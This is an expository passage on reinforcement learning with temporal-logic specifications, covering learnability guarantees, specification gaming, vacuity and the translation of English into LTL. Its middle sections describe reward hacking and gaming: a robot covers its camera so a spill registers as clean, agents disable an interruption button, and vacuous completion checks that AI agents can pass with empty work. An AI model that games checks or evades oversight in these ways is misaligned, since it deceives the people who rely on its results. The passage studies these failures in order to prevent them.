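In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, a condition that many of these objectives meet. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets the condition because later steps add little to the score. An LTL formula scores each run 0 or 1, so it meets the condition only if, for some H, the first H steps always determine the score, which makes the formula finitary.

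This condition assumes that the learner can obtain exact scores for infinite runs. For learners that must compute the scores, Yang and colleagues prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can approximate its score to any desired accuracy. They use these results to show that reward machines, geometric LTL and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues are all PAC-learnable. An objective that fails these conditions may still be learnable.

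This gives a guarantee about the reward in Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme for any fixed discount factors. But how close the factors must be to 1 for the reward to agree with the formula still depends on the unknown probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* cites this dependence as one of two reasons why methods with optimality guarantees are impractical. The other is that they need too many samples.

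Hahn and colleagues' reward scheme ends the run with some probability at each accepting transition and does not discount the steps before acceptance. In the two-switch example, the robot therefore receives the reward with exactly the probability that the door opens, whatever the setting, and the original impossibility argument applies.

### Guarantees in the limit

A learner can also run forever and guarantee only that its policies eventually become good. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could do this for all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that an algorithm by Le and others did so in 2024, by maximising long-run average reward with discount factors that approach 1.

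Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for formulas such as F goal. With probability 1, their algorithm outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage. It works by guessing p_min:

1. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that assumption, with ε and δ also equal to 1/2ᵏ.
2. The assumption eventually becomes true. If p_min is really 10⁻⁸, this happens at stage 27.
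3. The algorithm considers only policies that choose one action for each state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once ε is smaller than the gap, a policy within ε of the best must be optimal.
4. From then on, stage k fails with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

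The result extends to the rest of LTL, because an algorithm can reduce any LTL formula to reaching a certain set of states in the product of the environment and an automaton. But the learner cannot determine when it has passed the last bad stage, since that depends on p_min and the gap. The policy that results from stopping training at any given time therefore has no guarantee.

The number of runs in the proof is also far too large to use. With 10 states, 4 actions and a 10% rate of random exploration, the proof's bound on the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one run is already below 10⁻²² at stage 2. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore made practical adjustments for their experiments. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies' success rate settled at stage 2 in the median case. One benchmark was uninformative because no policy could reach the goal, which made every policy optimal.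 On another, which models philosophers sharing forks, the policy settled at stage 2, but the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best success probability only began to converge around stage 16, so the learner had a good policy long before it could confirm this from the bounds.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) offers a different long-run guarantee. Its algorithm's regret, which is the total shortfall compared with the best policy over all training episodes, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. Palasamudram and colleagues object that this still allows infinitely many bad policies. For example, a learner that fails in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops failing, even though it fails only 100 times in the first 10,000 episodes.

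### How much this matters in practice

These impossibility results concern the worst environment of a given size, so they do not show that learning fails in typical ones. The two switches are hard only when p is tiny. If p is 0.1, the lower bound for δ = 0.05 is 22 presses. Alur and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that existing algorithms for LTL work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggested that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. The high success rates of systems such as DeepLTL fit this view.

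In practice, many serious accidents are rare transitions with permanent consequences. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions per second, and a fault causes a collision with probability 10⁻⁸ per decision. In a year of continuous operation, it will have about three collisions. A test of a million decisions takes 28 hours and has a 99% chance of producing no collisions.

For finite runs, testing can still give a useful guarantee even if p_min is unknown. If the robot completes 1,000 independent delivery rounds without a collision, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk of a collision is below about 0.3% per round, as long as later rounds are like the tested ones. This does not show that the robot's policy is close to the best one.

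## Why can an agent satisfy the formula and still not do what was meant?

Maximising the probability of satisfying a formula φ is the same as maximising expected reward when every run that satisfies φ gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Switching from a reward function to a formula changes how the designer writes the objective, but the agent still optimises whatever the designer wrote, even if the formula is wrong.

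Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an agent receives and what its designer wants. When an agent scores well by exploiting the mismatch, researchers speak of specification gaming or reward hacking. For any policy,

P(wanted) = P(φ) − P(φ but not wanted) + P(wanted but not φ),

where a run is "wanted" if the designer would accept it. Training raises P(φ). If P(φ) reaches 1, the last term is 0, and the chance of a wanted run is 1 minus the chance of a run that satisfies φ but that the designer would reject. That chance can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a proof that the policy satisfies φ does not narrow it.

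### The case for logic

Alechina and Logan teach that declarative specifications are more precise and modular than reward functions, and that they mitigate reward gaming. The modularity claim has a solid basis, because every run that satisfies φ ∧ ψ also satisfies φ, so adding a clause never admits a run that the formula previously excluded. Adding a term to a reward function, however, can encourage behaviour that the function previously discouraged, for example when a bonus for speed outweighs the penalty for a collision.

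The agent can still trade one clause against another. A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the whole formula will accept a slightly higher risk of collision if this lowers the risk of a late delivery by more.

Readable clauses help a reviewer find mistakes in the formula itself, such as ¬G epoxy written where G ¬epoxy was meant. The reviewer can also notice that G(spill → F clean) sets no deadline. But the formula does not show how the camera decides that a floor is clean, or which requirements nobody wrote down.

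Checking has a similar limit, because a model checker tests whether a policy satisfies a formula, but only people can judge whether the formula matches what they want. The checker can help them by producing runs that satisfy the formula, which they can inspect for anything they dislike.

### A wrong label

Suppose there is soup on the floor and the robot has time for one action before its round ends. If it mops, the floor is clean, but reflections from the wet floor can make the image classifier misclassify it, so *clean* enters the trace with probability 0.95. If the robot hangs its cloth over the camera, the classifier always labels the dark image as clean. The clause G(spill → F clean) holds with probability 0.95 after mopping and 1 after covering the camera, so the optimal policy covers the camera.

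Giving the robot more time does not make the formula favour mopping. With n attempts, mopping satisfies the formula with probability 1 − 0.05ⁿ, which is below 1 for every finite n. With unlimited attempts, the two policies tie.

A better classifier may not help either. If it recognised a mopped floor 99.9% of the time, covering the camera with a cloth would still be optimal. The designer has to make a covered camera register as clean less often than a mopped floor does. Accuracy on ordinary pictures of floors is little evidence of this, because a hospital's test images are unlikely to include any taken through a cloth.

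*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats such tampering with sensors as a special case of reward hacking. It notes that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state recorded its effects, and the same is true of a formula. The designer can add G ¬covered, which says the camera is never covered, but this needs a sensor for *covered* that the robot cannot tamper with. Even then, the robot may be able to turn the camera towards a clean wall.

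Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found the same weakness in software that decides when an AI agent's work is finished. They call a check self-attested if the party being judged controls the value that the check reads. In one case, a rule required every "pass" verdict to include an explanation. The program tested this by reading text that the verdict object itself supplied, so an object with an empty explanation could return "looks-fine". Their remedy is to read a value that the party being judged cannot control. In the hospital, this value might come from a ceiling camera out of the robot's reach.

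### An omitted requirement

Now suppose all the labels are correct. The robot can reach the ward through a busy waiting room, with a 1% risk of a collision. It can also prop open a fire door with a chair and go that way, with no risk of a collision. The formula F delivered ∧ G ¬collision ∧ G(spill → F clean) holds with probability 0.99 on the first route and 1 on the second. The robot props the fire door open because that route has the higher probability and no clause mentions the door.

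Once somebody notices the problem, it is easy to fix by adding G ¬fire_door_open. Extra clauses never admit new runs, so a cautious designer can begin with a long list of prohibitions, but the robot may soon be unable to satisfy them all.

### Vacuous satisfaction

Suppose the hospital wants the robot to help patients who call out, and writes G(call → F answered), where *call* is true when the robot's microphone picks up a call. If the robot stays in the service corridors, where its microphone picks up no calls, *call* is never true, and the robot satisfies the formula on every run without answering anybody. Similarly, a boat that never touches an arrow tile satisfies the LTL specification for the boat race.

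People who verify hardware have known about this problem for decades. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) discuss the requirement that an acknowledgment follow every request, which a system satisfies if it never receives a request. They cite researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

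Under the original definition, a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula leaves the result unchanged. If the part occurs only once, a single replacement is enough to test this. In G(call → F answered), the checker replaces F answered with "false", the hardest requirement to meet, which reduces the formula to G ¬call. If the system satisfies this too, F answered did not affect the result. Detecting vacuity then takes one more run of the model checker.

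Parts of a formula that occur several times are harder to handle, and Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a more robust definition of vacuity for them. Detecting vacuity remains in the same complexity class as model checking for LTL, but in general it is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*.

Some checks need no model. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes a tool that looks for formulas that are always true or always false, redundant clauses, and parts that never affect the result. The tool can also flag recorded runs that satisfy a requirement vacuously.

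In hardware, a vacuous pass is usually an accident, but a learning agent may arrive at one because avoiding the trigger is easier than meeting the obligation. A vacuous pass is not always bad. A robot that never spills anything satisfies the spill clause vacuously, which is what the hospital wants, although its record provides no evidence that it would mop up a spill.

### When no policy can satisfy everything

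Suppose the robot can go through the lobby or the basement. The lobby route satisfies its formula with probability 0.92, and in the other 8% of runs the robot hits a visitor. The basement route satisfies it with probability 0.90, and in the other 10% a locked door stops the robot and the meal never arrives. Maximising the probability of satisfying the formula sends the robot through the lobby, although almost any hospital would choose the basement.

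A reward function can do better here. If the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 for a missing meal, the expected loss is 8 points through the lobby and 0.1 through the basement. The designer can get the same result by giving each clause its own penalty, as restraining bolts do, but then has to choose the numbers.

### An audit of trained agents

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) examines how each clause affected what agents learned. Its audit compares three rewards: the environment's task reward, an acceptance reward given at the end of a run that satisfies the formula, and the acceptance reward with potential-based shaping.

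The cleanest example is FrozenLake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through a hole in the ice. The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The formula's last clause requires an agent that steps on the optional square *act* to visit *reset* later. One route passes through both squares, and another avoids *act*. Both take eight moves, earn the same task reward and satisfy the formula. If *reset* is replaced with "false", the clause becomes G ¬act, which fails on the first route and holds on the second. The requirement to visit *reset* therefore applies only to the first route.

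Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each reward. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs in which the reset clause made no difference. Policies trained with the acceptance reward scored 0.24 higher on average than other trained policies with about the same satisfaction probability and task reward. Policies trained with shaping scored 0.17 lower, and those trained with the task reward showed no clear difference.

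The shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so the difference comes from which optimal policy the learner happened to find. The two usual measures, satisfaction probability and task reward, do not reveal this difference. Bacchiani recommends testing such agents in situations that force the trigger to occur.

In other environments, the choice of reward decided whether the agents satisfied the formula at all:

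| Environment and measure | Task reward | Acceptance reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Interruptibility: agents that pressed the button | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 9 × 9 grid: agents that learned to satisfy the formula | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15 × 9 grid: agents that learned to satisfy the formula | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent Supervisor: satisfaction probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

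In Safe Interruptibility, a button disables the mechanism that lets a supervisor stop the agent. The formula is F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed. Agents trained on it never pressed the button, but their satisfaction probability was only 0.5, the highest any policy can reach. An interruption keeps the agent from its goal, so a run can violate the formula even when the agent behaved as intended.

The formula succeeds here only because of its second clause. If the designer had written only F goal, pressing the button would have raised the satisfaction probability from 0.5 to 1, and the formula would have encouraged the same behaviour as the task reward. A designer who thought of the button could also have penalised pressing it in the task reward.

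The two grids, which come from published work on shields, require the agent to visit coloured squares in order while avoiding hazards. Without shaping, agents failed even after a million episodes with the task reward and two million with the acceptance reward. With shaping, they needed at most 3,000 episodes. The formula was therefore satisfiable, and the difficulty was in learning from such rare rewards.

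Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the policies can give a misleading answer about whether the clause influenced training. If a policy satisfies the full formula with probability 1, it also satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1, so it is optimal for both. The two trained agents may then differ only because training produced different optimal policies.

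Many weakened formulas can't be used in the experiment for simpler reasons. For example, weakening two different parts of a formula can produce the same formula. Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications, 149 from DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. They contained 4,526 places where part of a formula could be weakened, and 631 of these passed the screen.

Training agents on two mutually exclusive objectives is a better test of whether a formula shapes behaviour than weakening a clause. In FrozenLake, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit *act* and 50 to avoid it. Every agent learned its objective, and the squares the two groups visited differed more than chance would explain (p = 0.0005). Training on a formula can therefore measurably shape behaviour.

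All these environments are small enough to compute the best policy exactly, and the agents stored their action values in tables. FrozenLake is the only environment where equally successful policies differed in vacuity depending on the reward. For a neural network, Bacchiani expects that sampled runs could be used to estimate satisfaction and vacuity. Determining whether the environment forces a clause to be vacuous would require approximations, and the labels would be statistical rather than exact.

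### Reward hacking in theory

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking for pairs of objectives. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under a proxy, the reward that the designer actually wrote. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom never ranks an outcome above one the owner prefers. A proxy that gives points only for the attic can do so, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

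That example allows only deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not relax this condition.

A short argument gives the same result for formulas, if a policy may toss a coin at the start of a run and then follow one of two others. Suppose the written formula does not distinguish two policies that the designer ranks differently. For the robot, these are delivering the meal normally and delivering it with the fire door propped open:

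| Policy | Satisfies the written formula | Does what the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver normally with probability 0.99, otherwise stay in the kitchen | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Always prop the fire door open | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two policies satisfy the formula equally often, but the designer prefers one of them. If the preferred policy is given a small enough chance of failure, the designer still prefers it, but the other policy now satisfies the formula more often. The same construction works for any formula that misses a distinction the designer cares about, unless all policies satisfy the formula equally often.

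If the designer considers only a finite set of policies, there is usually a different proxy that never misleads. Skalse and colleagues proved this for sets with at least two policies that behave differently, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem needs a further condition to exclude some degenerate sets.

Hackability is a very strict notion. Skalse and colleagues point out that it covers even policies that no learner would find, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if optimising it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

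Covering the camera also counts as reward hacking under this definition. If the hospital's existing routine usually includes mopping, the label *clean* is a good guide to the state of the floor under that routine. But optimising for the label leaves the floor dirtier than the routine did.

### Passing the test without doing the task

The same failures occur when AI agents write software or documents and an automatic check determines whether they have finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check a gate, and a gate vacuous if it passes when the work is missing. An agent facing a vacuous gate can finish in one attempt by deleting the file.

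One of their gates, for an agent that had to repair a set of financial accounts, checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it never examined a citation to a report missing from the list. It passed the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100".

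Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own catalogue of 69 tasks with deliberately damaged work and found 47 vacuous gates in code that had already shipped and passed review. Reviewers are likely to miss such gates because each condition is correct by itself. The count covers loopholes in only one group's code and doesn't measure how often agents used them.

After the researchers repaired the gates against the first set of defects, the gates rejected all 209 damaged versions in the original test. When the researchers then left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged versions. The perfect score was therefore weak evidence that the gates would catch other defects.

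One remedy for vacuity is to require that there be work to check. The repaired ledger gate does this by checking that every original transaction is still there. This does not work for the robot's spill clause, because nobody wants a formula that requires a spill. Instead, the hospital can test the clause by pouring some soup on the floor.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes much more ambitious uses of formal specifications. In its framework, an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification under that model.

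They acknowledge that a proxy for "harm" may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it, so a specification for a powerful system may have to be highly accurate. They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should optimise, so most of them face the problem of misspecification.

Their framework reduces one source of trouble by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, after which it gains nothing by optimising further for it. Suppose the hospital requires only that the floor register as clean with probability at least 0.9 after a spill. Mopping meets this threshold, so the robot no longer gains by covering the camera. But covering the camera meets it too, and if the robot is also trying to save time, it may still do that instead of mopping.

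In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that the framework moves the problem without solving it. Developers still have to show that the world model matches reality, and there are gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is extremely sceptical that verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI. Dickson accepts that AI can help with proofs, but thinks many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification.

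*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives four replies about specifications:

- A safety specification can be more modest than a full account of human preferences. It can list the states that a system must not enter in one particular setting, and leave performance to a separate objective.
- A verifier may only have to show that a cautious backup controller could still take over and bring the system back to safety.
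- Narrow AI tools can search for surprising consequences of a draft specification.
- An explicit specification is open to inspection by many people, unlike the effects of training a model on written principles.

The first reply is convincing where harm corresponds to something measurable, such as the load on a power line. The essay itself describes the approach as unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The backup controller reduces how far ahead the verifier has to predict the system's behaviour, but the designer still has to say which states are safe. Inspection is better at finding faulty clauses than missing ones, although a tool that generates unexpected runs could help with both.

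Even a correct specification can fail if the world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and derives a limited time horizon within which serious reversals cannot occur. These results apply to systems that choose policies by their value under one imperfect model. Defenders of guaranteed safety instead want a model that allows for everything the real world might do. A safety proof that covers all those possibilities does not depend on ranking policies correctly, but such a model is harder to build, and some safe policies may fail the check.

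Dalrymple initially directed a programme based on these ideas that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that a proof checker is much harder to reward hack than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is a real advantage, since an agent could pass tests by handling only the listed cases, but it does not protect against a wrong specification. If the specification requires only that debits always equal credits, a program that empties the ledger can come with a valid proof that it complies.

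This problem is central to the programme's later plans. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit both carefully. The programme is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann also considers a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" less likely than it was when the programme began. The programme now concentrates on uses such as secure software, where engineers have more experience of writing specifications.

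## Where do correct formulas come from?

A designer may know exactly what the robot should do and still write the wrong formula, such as ¬G epoxy instead of G ¬epoxy. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies such mistakes. The work began after a research talk whose short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first surveyed 90 students in a logic course, who also made up questions for each other. The most revealing questions went into three further rounds, with simple sentences about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied a formula. These are the shares of wrong translations:

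| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and the most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always".

### One missing operator

Suppose the hospital wants the floor to be clean at some point after every spill. The table compares the correct formula with four wrong ones on three traces. In the first two traces, the floor is clean at step 0 and the robot spills soup at step 1. In the third, the robot spills it at step 0. "Left" means the floor is never clean again.

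| Formula | Spill at step 1, mopped up | Spill at step 1, left | Spill at step 0, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(spill → F clean) | True | False | False |
| spill → F clean | True | True | False |
| F spill → F clean | True | True | False |
| F(spill → clean) | True | True | True |
| G(spill → clean) | False | False | False |

The second formula lacks the G, so it covers only spills at step 0. The third requires only that the floor be clean at some time if there is ever a spill, so a floor that was clean only before the spill satisfies it. The fourth is true if any step has no spill. The last requires the floor to be clean at the moment of the spill.

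*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that uses mistakes like these to generate wrong options for multiple-choice questions. A learner who picks a wrong option sees a trace on which it differs from the right answer. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. A missing or imagined G accounted for 29% of the errors. Users mostly choose between formulas or judge traces, so this error rate is not comparable with the rates for writing formulas from scratch.

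### Mistakes that experience does not cure

Another frequent mistake is to read "φ until ψ" as if ψ need never happen. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud did so at least once. A reviewer who makes this mistake will think that ¬collision U delivered allows a robot to stay in the kitchen forever. Greenman and colleagues seem to misjudge an "until" formula themselves. They call (G red) U ¬red unsatisfiable, but under their own definition it is true of every trace on which the red light is off at step 0, because there is no earlier step at which G red must hold.

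"The robot rings the bell exactly once" is also difficult. A common answer is F(ring ∧ X G ¬ring), which says that at some point the robot rings and never rings again. But this is true of a robot that rings fifty times and then stops, because the formula can refer to the last ring. The correct formula also excludes earlier rings:

¬ring U (ring ∧ X G ¬ring)

Greenman and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found this mistake in the answers of 14 people, some of them from a research symposium on temporal logics for finite traces. People from the symposium and their research groups got 34% of their formulas wrong. Students on a course about LTLf got 21% and 25% wrong in two successive years, and beginners got more than 60% wrong. These figures are weak evidence of which group is more skilled, because the groups did not all answer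 the same questions and many of the symposium's participants had only 15 minutes. The number of mistakes the specialists made matters more, because the sentences were so simple.

Some errors are specific to finite traces. Seven answers did not reflect that no finite trace with a red light can satisfy G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because each red light must be followed two steps later by another.

Engineers have tools that these participants lacked. A model checker may return a counterexample that makes the mistake obvious, but not if the same misunderstanding went into both the system and the formula. Every group in the 2024 study made fewer mistakes when judging traces than when writing formulas, so a designer could reasonably ask a tool for a few traces that a draft formula accepts and a few that it rejects, then judge whether each one should be allowed.

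### Translation by language models

Language models can draft a formula from an ordinary sentence. One tool for this, nl2spec, shows the user how it arrived at the draft. According to Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, it asks the model for an explanation, a list of sub-translations that link parts of the sentence to parts of the formula, and the complete formula. Suppose the sentence is "Whenever the robot spills something, it mops until the floor is clean", and the model answers:

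| Part of the sentence | Sub-translation |
|---|---|
| "the robot spills something" | spill |
| "it mops until the floor is clean" | mop U clean |
| the whole sentence | spill → (mop U clean) |

The user can see that nothing corresponds to "whenever" and add a line that translates it as G. The tool puts the corrected list into its next prompt, and the model can then produce G(spill → (mop U clean)). A careful user may also notice that this formula requires the robot to mop in the same step as the spill, and change the second line to X(mop U clean). The user still has to understand the fragments, but reading short formulas is easier than writing long ones.

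Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, measured how often models get the whole formula right. They generated 1,475 formulas at random, turned each into English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the result. A program then checked whether each translated formula was true of exactly the same traces as the original:

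| Model | Instructions only | With examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 59% |
| Mistral Medium | 51% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 47% |

Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what the best ones can now do. Many of the formulas are also more convoluted than anything a hospital would ask for, with up to nine levels of nested temporal operators. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while sentence length mattered much less. But even on 42 simpler requirements from an older benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 69% and GPT-5.5 only 74% without examples, a difference of two requirements.

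Accuracy was lower still when the model had to connect the sentence to a particular robot's surroundings, in this case a floor with coloured regions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48% of these instructions correctly. Bayat and colleagues then synthesised controllers for 97% of the correct formulas that their software could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula. Translation was therefore by far the least reliable step in turning a sentence into robot behaviour.

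Translating descriptions into other formal languages seems no easier. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. However, they rate the certainty of most evidence in this field as very low.

Asking a model for a formula several times helps only if someone can recognise the correct one. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, and measured the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If two of the five attempts are correct, this chance is 40% for one attempt and 90% for three, but a user must still recognise the correct formula. They also measured how often a model repeats the same formula. Repetition does not show that a formula is correct, because a model can give the same wrong formula all five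 times.

### Training a translator

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time intervals, and with them more ways to go wrong. Fang, Jin and colleagues, in *RESTL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, train a fairly small model, LLaMA 3-8B, to write STL. They first train it on pairs of sentences and formulas. It then produces several candidates for each sentence, which they score in four ways:

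- the share of the reference formula's atomic propositions that the candidate contains;
- the similarity between the original sentence and an English rendering of the candidate;
- how close the candidate's length is to that of the reference formula;
- the longest sequence of symbols that the two formulas share.

For each score, a separate reward model learns to predict which of two candidates is better, starting with easy cases. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the translator to maximise a weighted sum of the four rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model.

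RESTL reached a formula accuracy of 68% on one dataset and 60% on another, against 56% and 45% for the best earlier system. This measure compares formulas symbol by symbol, so a correct formula can score lower if it is written differently. Five annotators who compared outputs directly also preferred RESTL, judging it better than the earlier system in 59% of cases on the first dataset and worse in 16%.

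The rewards are imperfect measures of whether a translation is correct. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a signal "remains" below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote F_[1,3] instead of G_[1,3], so the signal only had to be below 0.3 at some point in that interval. This formula gets full marks for its propositions and length, and nearly full marks for shared symbols. Only the comparison of English sentences can penalise it much. In a sample of 100 formulas from the finished system, Fang and colleagues still counted 15 errors in operators and 18 in numbers.

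### Matching the sentence or the intention

All these accuracies measure agreement with a reference formula, which may not express what the speaker meant. Bayat and colleagues' prompt contains the example "if p holds, then from that point on q must always hold", translated as p → G q. This formula requires nothing unless p holds at step 0. A hospital that says "if the fire alarm sounds, then from that point on the doors must stay unlocked" surely means an alarm at any time, which is G(alarm → G unlocked). A model that gave this formula would be closer to what the hospital meant, but it would be marked wrong if the reference followed the prompt's example and left out the outer G.

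Mistranslations can come from the English itself. When Bayat and colleagues reviewed paraphrases that every model had mistranslated, they rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points. Greenman and colleagues used "the blue light will turn on" to mean F blue, but some participants reasonably required the light to be off first.

Bayat and colleagues' system translates the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it before synthesising a controller. They leave measuring how much this helps to future work. The check should catch a wrong number or a missing condition, but a back-translation that begins "if the alarm sounds" would hide the ambiguity in question. Showing the user a concrete run would expose it. For example, the alarm could sound at step 5 and the doors lock at step 10, and the user would say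 whether that is acceptable.

### Inferring formulas from examples

A designer who finds it easier to judge runs than to describe them can label some runs as good and others as bad, and let an algorithm search for a formula that is true of the good ones and false of the bad ones. Researchers call this specification mining. Some formula almost always fits the labels, because it can describe the good runs one by one. Algorithms therefore usually look for a short formula, which researchers hope will also classify new runs correctly.

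Finding the shortest formula is NP-hard even in a simple case with one good run, in which conditions c₁, …, cₘ all hold at every step. In each bad run, some of these conditions fail at every step and the rest always hold.

1. Nothing changes during these runs, so temporal operators make no difference.
2. A formula must mention at least one failed condition from each bad run. Otherwise it cannot distinguish that run from the good one.
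3. Joining the mentioned conditions with "and" is enough to reject every bad run.
4. The shortest formula therefore uses the smallest set of conditions that includes a failure from every bad run.

Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. The difficulty is all in the search, because checking a proposed formula against the listed runs is easy.

The other problem is that many formulas fit the same data, and more computation does not solve it. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, consider a robot that learns to set a table by watching a person. If the person always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, this may be a rule or a coincidence. If the person always puts down four objects in the same order, 40 different sets of ordering rules fit, from no rule to a complete order. A demonstration in a different order would rule out many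 of them, but a person with fixed habits will never give one.

### Acting on several possible formulas

Shah and colleagues keep a probability distribution over formulas. They give a run a score of 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it violates, and offer four rules for combining the scores.

Suppose three members of staff each remember a different hospital rule. Rule A is to use the east corridor, rule B is to pass the nurses' station in the west corridor, and rule C is to stay out of the east corridor. The robot has to choose one corridor. East satisfies only A, while west satisfies B and C. The last two columns show the robot's choice for two sets of probabilities for A, B and C:

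| Criterion | What the robot maximises | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfaction of the most probable formula | East | East |
| Maximum coverage | The number of formulas satisfied | West | West |
| Minimum regret | The score weighted by probability | West | East |
| Chance constrained | The same, using only the most probable formulas that together reach 70% | East | East |

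Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas hold most of the probability.

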